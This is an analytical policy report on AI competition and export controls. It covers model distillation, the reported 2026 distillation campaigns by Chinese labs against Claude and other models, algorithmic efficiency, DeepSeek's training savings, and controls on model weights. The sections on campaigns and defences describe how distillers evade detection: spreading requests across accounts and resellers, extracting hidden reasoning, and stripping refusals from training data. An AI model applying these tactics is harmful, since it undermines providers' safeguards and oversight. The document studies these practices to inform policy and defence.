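In distillation, a model called the student learns to imitate another model, the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next in some text. The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

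ordinary loss = −ln(student's probability for the real next token)

Distillation in the strict sense replaces the real token with the teacher's full set of probabilities:

distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token × ln(student's probability for that token))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a high". The teacher gives "fever" 50 per cent, "temperature" 30 and "pulse" 20, while the student gives them 20, 30 and 50. The loss is 1.30, and it would fall to 1.03 if the student matched the teacher's probabilities. Training therefore raises the student's probability for "fever" and lowers it for "pulse".

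A customer of ChatGPT or Claude normally receives only the words, so a competitor has to treat them as ordinary training text. The teacher in this example will write "pulse" one time in five, and training on that answer pushes the student's probability for "pulse" even higher, which is the wrong direction. These errors cancel out over many answers if the provider picks words according to the teacher's unaltered probabilities, because the ordinary loss, averaged over everything the teacher might write, then equals the distillation loss. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples.

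Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes strict distillation through an API impossible. He prefers to call the text-only version synthetic data, but most people in the policy debate call both versions distillation.

### What a developer does with the answers

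CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for the answers at different stages of training. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate a much smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct solution.

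The simplest way to use a stronger model is to have it write new training material, such as solutions to programming problems. Its step-by-step reasoning is more valuable than its final answers, because the student model can imitate the method as well as the result. Many American developers hide this reasoning, so competitors try to get the model to reveal or reconstruct it. A stronger model can also clean data a developer already has, for instance by finding subtle mistakes in worked solutions.

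The remaining use is grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has rewritten a large piece of software in another programming language without breaking anything takes a capable model.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that using models to grade the student's attempts contributes much, because model graders are unreliable and a developer could hardly afford to have the strongest models grade as many attempts as reinforcement learning needs. He thinks the important use of distillation is fine-tuning the student on a stronger model's reasoning, which gives it a starting point in a field where it is weak.

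### What the American companies reported

In February 2026 three American developers reported distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
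| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not say who was responsible. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

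Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued the outputs. Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation and has long supported chip controls.

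Lambert estimated that the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot of data for fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. But a developer may use many tokens to clean a small dataset, so the amount used in training could be far lower.

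CNAS says that even a third of the total would exceed the fine-tuning dataset of DeepSeek's R1, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times as much. An equal split is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. On Lambert's assumption, its share was 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, though he thought the other two companies' data could meaningfully improve theirs. These figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found and disclosed.

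### What Chinese documents show

Chinese researchers also describe distillation openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them.

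Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A later project involving the food-delivery company Meituan trained a small model on plans written by GPT-4o for coordinating several AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread in China, including in industry. They are weaker evidence about the leading models, because a university paper can describe a small experiment that no company adopted. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to use American models for it.

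### How much a student gains

DeepSeek provided some useful data by distilling its own R1 into smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
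| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The training data was only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch estimates that without distillation, matching a given GPQA score would have taken several times as much pre-training computation, and matching a given MATH score over a hundred times as much.

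According to one of Epoch's notes, these student models learned from R1's full output probabilities. Another describes 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, which seems more like training on text. If so, a competitor could do something similar through an API, although DeepSeek had the advantage of seeing all of its own model's reasoning.

The saving depends heavily on the test, so Epoch also looked for models that were good at many things. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only 56 per cent of the time. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, and Epoch's "weak" guess from them is that distillation can reduce the computation needed for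 broad capability several-fold, but not tenfold.

The best controlled experiments are at a much smaller scale. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and predicted each student's loss to within about 1 per cent. Their formula has this general form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + a gap that shrinks with the student's size and training data

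The gap also depends on how much stronger the teacher is. A stronger teacher helps at first, but beyond some point it makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. So a developer with a small model can't always gain by copying the strongest model available. Lambert reports something similar from open research projects, where the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model".

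Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training using the same amount of computation. If a developer has to train the teacher too, ordinary training of the student works better. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient up to some amount of computation, which is higher for larger students, and beyond that ordinary training does just as well. A restricted developer is in the second, more favourable situation because its competitor has already paid to train the teacher.

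However, these experiments trained students on English web text using the teacher's full probabilities, and measured how well the students predicted text. They don't show how much coding skill a company can get from an API. Some students also outperformed their teachers, so relying on distillation doesn't necessarily keep a developer behind the company whose model it distills.

### What distillation can't supply

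CNAS argues that chip controls limit the computing power available to "absorb" distilled outputs. The fine-tuning itself is fairly cheap. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters could train once on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range, with:

6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than 3 per cent of the computation that DeepSeek-V3 took. The 760 H100s that the November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent out without a licence could do the smaller computation in three and a half days.

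The other stages need much more, including a strong pre-trained model to fine-tune and chips for running experiments and serving customers. Reinforcement learning is also hard to outsource, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the computation. Lambert thinks the contribution of distillation has shrunk as developers have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

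Chips and distilled data are therefore partly substitutes and partly complements. Distillation saves a developer the computation needed to produce its own training examples, but those examples are of limited use without chips for the rest of its work. Anthropic concludes from this that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls.

As a rough illustration, suppose chip controls cut a developer's computing power from 100 units to 10, and distillation makes those 10 as useful as 30. The developer has regained 20 of the 90 units it lost, a displacement rate of 22 per cent. If distillation makes them as useful as 50, the rate is 44 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because a developer with plenty of chips would have distilled as well. American developers also use distillation. The start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling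 model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

### The main reason, or one of several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an AI researcher accepts that distilled data is a very efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, but does not expect a massive slowdown if Chinese companies lost access to it.

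According to CNAS, nobody can yet determine how much capability distillation transfers, because outsiders can't run the obvious experiment, which is to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. They have neither the original model nor its training data, and the distilled answers are scattered across several American companies' records. A realistic test would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

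It's hard to tell how much capability distillation can transfer by comparing finished models. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers have put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for.

Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which suggests that Claude's outputs were in their training data but not that those outputs made them capable. Researchers also check whether words that one model uses unusually often appear in another's writing. Epoch mentions that this method suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but also that people have similarly suggested that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's.

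Timing can sometimes rule out a claim that a particular model was distilled. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3, though it could help later models. An earlier version of Claude could still have contributed.

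Better evidence may come from seeing which developers slow down when they lose access to the models they distill from. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on a technology blog, predicts that losing access would set Chinese labs back temporarily and hurt independent developers most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that safeguards against distillation have already contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the independent developer Z.AI.

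As OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards shut it out, Moonshot switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. A Chinese developer can also distil an open-weight model without anyone's permission, including one that another Chinese company has already improved by distillation. Open-weight models would remain available even if American companies coordinated their defences.

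### Do the safeguards survive?

Anthropic says models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but doesn't report testing this. The claim is almost certainly right about some safeguards and uncertain about others.

A provider may run separate programs that block dangerous requests and may watch accounts for signs of misuse. These protections stay on the provider's servers, so a distilled model can't inherit them. Developers also train refusals into the model, and a student can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals. But a developer building a student by asking only for computer code will collect very few refusals, and can delete them.

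The developer can also choose which of the teacher's behaviors to change. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House warns that distillers can deliberately remove security protections.

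The teacher's safeguards have some effect on the student's abilities. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that explanation won't be in the data collected from it. Refusals help less with cyberattacks, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which a distiller can collect. The student's developer can also add its own safeguards, so the finished model won't necessarily be unsafe. To find out how many protections survive distillation, researchers would need to give the same dangerous requests to the teacher, the student, and a similar student trained without the teacher's outputs.

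### Defences and their limits

Providers check who their customers are and look for suspicious patterns of use. A single request to analyse some data is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of linked accounts suggest that someone is building a dataset. Anthropic is also developing ways to make its outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Hiding the model's reasoning already does this to some extent, but it also prevents honest users from inspecting that reasoning.

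To avoid detection, distillers spread requests across many accounts and several providers, so each provider sees only some of them. They often go through resellers whose other customers have ordinary reasons for using the model. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with model developers. According to CNAS, American companies also hesitate to share warning signs because they are unsure what competition and privacy law allow. CNAS recommends official guidance on those laws and a shared database of coded signatures that would let companies match suspicious requests without revealing customers' text.

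Interconnects is sceptical that any of these defences can stop distillation, and considers restricting chip sales much more effective. A company could keep its best model out of the API and offer it only inside its own products, but would lose a large part of its business. The delay at Z.AI suggests that defences can at least make distillation harder.

### American policy

In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation campaigns and promised that the government would share information with American companies. But he wrote that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes his argument that their abilities may not last as defences improve.

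In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. The scale is good evidence that the companies put a lot of effort into distillation, but they could have done so even if it helped them only a little.

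Such accusations could lead to penalties under the proposed *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). The State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would have to decide formally whether to add them to the Entity List, and the government could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A separate bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance for companies (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

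Adding a developer to the Entity List might not stop American companies from serving it, because BIS doesn't currently treat answers from an API as a controlled item. CNAS wants the president to ban such services by emergency order, and Congress to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*. Export rules that count only the computation used to train the student model also don't account for what the teacher model contributed.

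### Where is the line?

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique and accuses the United States of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the American response aims to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests.

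The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic says much the same. The American complaint is about how the Chinese companies got access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train a competitor without permission, whereas anyone can download Kimi K2.5. Opening accounts under false identities may break American fraud law whatever the customer does with the answers. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

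The line is harder to draw when there is no fraud. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet SUN MEDIA, sets out objections to H.R. 8283. The bill relies heavily on violations of a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a federal penalty could depend on a clause that a company recently rewrote. Critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source development and safety research.

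Some Chinese researchers have their own reasons for wanting less distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Wang Xiang, a Fudan researcher, has written that Chinese AI companies must give up their "reliance on shortcuts".

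## How far can better algorithms replace missing hardware?

A developer that is short of chips can also try to get more out of the ones it has. Better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, probably several-fold every year. This has helped Chinese developers a great deal, but it has also helped their better-equipped rivals, and some improvements help the developers with the most computing power most.

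### Measuring efficiency

Suppose an old training method needs 10^24 operations to reach some test score and a new one needs 10^23. The new method is then ten times as efficient at that score. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain like this:

performance of the new method with C ÷ f(C) operations = performance of the old method with C operations

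Here f(C) is the gain in efficiency. Most earlier studies treat it as the same for small and large training runs, which may be a mistake.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from finished models. Researchers choose a score, find the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measure how fast the required computation falls. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to all the data at once.

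Estimates for language models are mostly higher and much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain at about 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, puts it at about 6-fold. The 60× figure in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from one way of averaging the data, but its author's overall guess is 20-fold. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since raised his guess to 10-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

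| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training computation secret, and because the statistical models rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. That assumption could make the 2024 estimate of the rate as much as nine times too high, according to a critique that Epoch AI describes as potentially devastating.

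Distillation also inflates the estimates. Researchers usually count only the computation used to train the student, so the benefit of the teacher's training is mistaken for a gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation.

Controlled experiments give a lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold over the period, and better model designs and training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

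Any developer can download these text collections, so a chip restriction doesn't prevent that part of the gain. However, careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also think better model designs helped mainly by making it possible to use more computing power. Such designs are of limited help to a company that can't get more computing power.

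### The price of using a model

The price of using a finished model, a different measure, has been falling about 13-fold a year at a fixed test score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

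The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Prices therefore reflect profit margins and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of algorithms by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that compares several estimates.

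When a model takes less computing power to run, a country with few chips can serve more people. But as Gomes points out, a country that can run someone else's model efficiently still can't necessarily train its own.

### Three savings in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary network uses all its weights for every token. Most of V3's layers each contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small part of the network, called the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight that score highest. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so training takes about 220 billion operations per token instead of the 4 trillion it would take to use them all.

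That is an 18-fold reduction in arithmetic, but the real reduction is much smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would be better than V3. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that an ordinary model needs about twice the computation to reach the same score. The experts also take up memory even when idle. At one byte per weight, V3 fills 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. Mixture-of-experts therefore needs less processing power but more memory, which Chinese chipmakers are especially short of.

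DeepSeek's second saving is in memory. To write each token, a language model uses information from every earlier token. To avoid recalculating that information each time, it stores keys, which are used to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and values, which hold the information retrieved from them. With V3's dimensions, the keys and values for each token would normally take 32,768 numbers in each of 61 layers. DeepSeek trained the model to compress each layer's 32,768 numbers into 576. At two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed for a 100,000-token document from about 400 gigabytes to 7.

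In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20 of the layers that look back over the whole text read a memory compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a million-token text, each of these layers reads about 7,800 entries. Another 21 layers use a quick search to select at most 512 entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model trained on its first trillion tokens with ordinary attention before switching to the selective kind. Compression mainly lowers the cost of running a model, so estimates of training efficiency largely leave out its benefits.

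The third saving is low-precision training. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. These take half the space, and an H100 can process about twice as many per second, but they round more coarsely. In a simplified version with evenly spaced values, an 8-bit number can represent whole numbers from −127 to 127. If the largest number in a table is 12.7, each step has to be 0.1, and a value of 0.04 rounds to zero. DeepSeek limited this error by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that a large value reduces precision only within its own block, and by adding up the results at higher precision.

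The export rules already allow for this kind of saving, because a chip's total processing performance (TPP) takes the bit length into account.

### What the $5.6 million figure leaves out

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, which many commentators took as evidence that the chip controls had failed. The figure is the 2.8 million chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report says, and it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. If each of the cluster's 2,048 chips cost $25,000, like the H100s in Epoch's smuggling cases, the chips alone would have cost about $51 million.

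Some of the missing research can be estimated. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated the computation used to develop 36 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek developed five of them, and its published experiments on those five total about 5.4 × 10^23 operations, or 16 per cent of V3's final training run. This is a minimum, because companies rarely publish their failed experiments.

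Even the incomplete figure for V3 is less surprising next to the general trend. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, about 18 times as much as V3's final training run 21 months later. That is a fall of about 5-fold a year, well within Epoch AI's range for ordinary progress. The comparison is rough because the two costs probably don't cover the same things, but hardware scarcity isn't needed to explain V3's low cost.

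### Did the chip shortage cause these savings?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company, but money never had been. He also estimated that China's best developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, partly because of weaker training methods and partly because of data. If he was right, almost two years of chip controls had not made Chinese developers more efficient than their rivals.

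Companies with plenty of chips also found many of the same savings. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from DeepSeek, and even that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. V3's low-precision training drew on three papers from British and American companies, two of which came out before the first chip controls. Google had built mixture-of-experts language models by 2021, and in 2023 it published another way to reduce the memory that attention uses, in which parts of the model share keys and values. Closed laboratories may have found more savings that they did not publish.

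DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is the best example of scarcity leading to better algorithms. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower chip-to-chip connections than H100s. It set aside about 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage data transfers, and arranged the calculations so that the chips kept working while data was in transit. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do this. But the work mostly recovered performance lost to the slower connections, so it did little to put DeepSeek ahead.

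Developing an innovation often takes little hardware. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations studied could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The original Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could repeat in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

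DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts needed far more, about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Eight H100s would take 14 months to do this, although a cluster of 760 would need less than five days. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. This seems right for innovations like those in the sample, but compute requirements are rising about 2.5-fold a year. By 2028 a typical innovation might take 10^24 operations and a thousand H100s. Barnett also counts only the compute used in the first paper on each idea, and proving that an idea works in a large model can take much more.

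DeepSeek has also increased scale rather than relying on efficiency alone. *DeepSeek-V4* reports training the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as were used for V3.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that the total efficiency gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2-fold. Together, including the change from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, they gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, the total stayed under 100-fold.

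The largest gains from better algorithms seem to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 operations, a large training run in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

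A gain like this widens the gap between large and small developers. In an earlier version of the results, which Epoch AI reproduces, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer with the larger of these compute budgets has 30 times as much computation as one with the smaller, but once both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, it has about 124 times as much effective compute, measured in LSTM terms.

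*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version as a formula:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, computing power) × computing power

In the earlier example, the restricted developer ends up with 55 units of computing power and its rival has 100. If algorithm quality is 50, they score 2,750 and 5,000. If quality doubles to 100, the rival's score doubles to 10,000, but the developer's rises only to 3,025 because it lacks the computing power to use algorithm quality above 55. The developer's capability falls from 55 per cent of its rival's to 30 per cent.

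Real progress is surely less lopsided, and the evidence for scale dependence is still thin. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extends their results across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope would change the figure a lot. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in data on published models and judged it negligible. Chinese developers adopted Transformers long ago, so they already have the biggest gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The study stops at 2023, so it doesn't show whether newer methods also favour scale, which is what matters now.

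If some methods work well only at large scale, a chip shortage could make them harder to discover, since they would look unimpressive in small tests. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. Developers who expect a shortage might instead look for methods that need less computing power, as the theory of induced innovation predicts.

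### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) introduced the access effect and the performance effect in relation to data. Pilz and colleagues applied them to computation, using an example of three developers. At first, none of them can build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender becomes able to build it, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the biggest spender has moved on to a better model.

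This assumes that everyone gets the same improvements, which growing secrecy makes less likely. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Secrecy favours the leader, as do improvements that give larger gains at larger scale, but followers benefit from published research and from distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

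If efficiency does spread evenly and each developer's computing power stays constant, the length of the delay is easy to calculate:

delay in years = ln(factor by which the restriction cuts computing power) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain | Delay if 100 units fall to 20 | Delay if 100 units fall to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 28 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 18 months | 7 months |
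| 10-fold | 8 months | 3 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 2 months |

If the aim is to match or beat a rival, the delay is also the rival's lead, and it lasts as long as the restriction does. Faster progress shortens the lead in months, though each month is then worth more. The value of a three-month lead depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct contests, such as financial trading, a slight advantage can bring most of the reward.

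If the aim is absolute, such as keeping a dangerous capability out of reach, the restriction only provides a delay. The 760 H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. If such a capability needs 10^26 operations today, it would come within reach of those chips after about three years and five months if better algorithms cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, and after about 19 months if they cut it 10-fold a year.

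Running a capable model becomes easy even sooner than training one. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Someone can misuse such a model with only the graphics card, even if it was trained on a large cluster. Defenders with better models may use that lag to find and repair software flaws. In biology, as Pilz and colleagues warn, even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

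## What happens when access to models or their weights is restricted?

Besides restricting chips, rented computing power and algorithms, a government can try to control the finished model by limiting who may use it over a network or hold a copy of its weights. The United States has tried both, but it never enforced its rule on weights and lifted its order on hosted models after 18 days. As a result, there is little evidence of how much use shifts elsewhere under such restrictions. Tests of a leading open-weight model give a better idea of what users who lose access could turn to.

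How much control a developer keeps depends on how an outsider gets the model:

| | What the outsider gets | Safeguards | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Answers | Everything the developer runs on its servers, plus trained refusals | Yes, within hours |
| A private copy of the weights, through export or theft | The whole model | Trained refusals only | Perhaps from a customer, not from a thief |
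| Published weights | The whole model, for everyone | Trained refusals only | No |

Export rules do little against theft, because thieves bypass the licensing process. The developer has to rely on its own security, though the size of the weights file helps a little. Copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes takes about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, copying takes 26 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because the answers they receive are short pieces of text. Gomes also lists trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield the weights from other software on the same machine.

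### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a foreign direct product rule for these weights, so a model trained abroad with American technology could need a licence too. BIS also warned American cloud providers that a foreign company's American subsidiary could pay them to train an advanced model and then take the weights abroad.

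Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to most destinations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The part of the rule most directly relevant to theft set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

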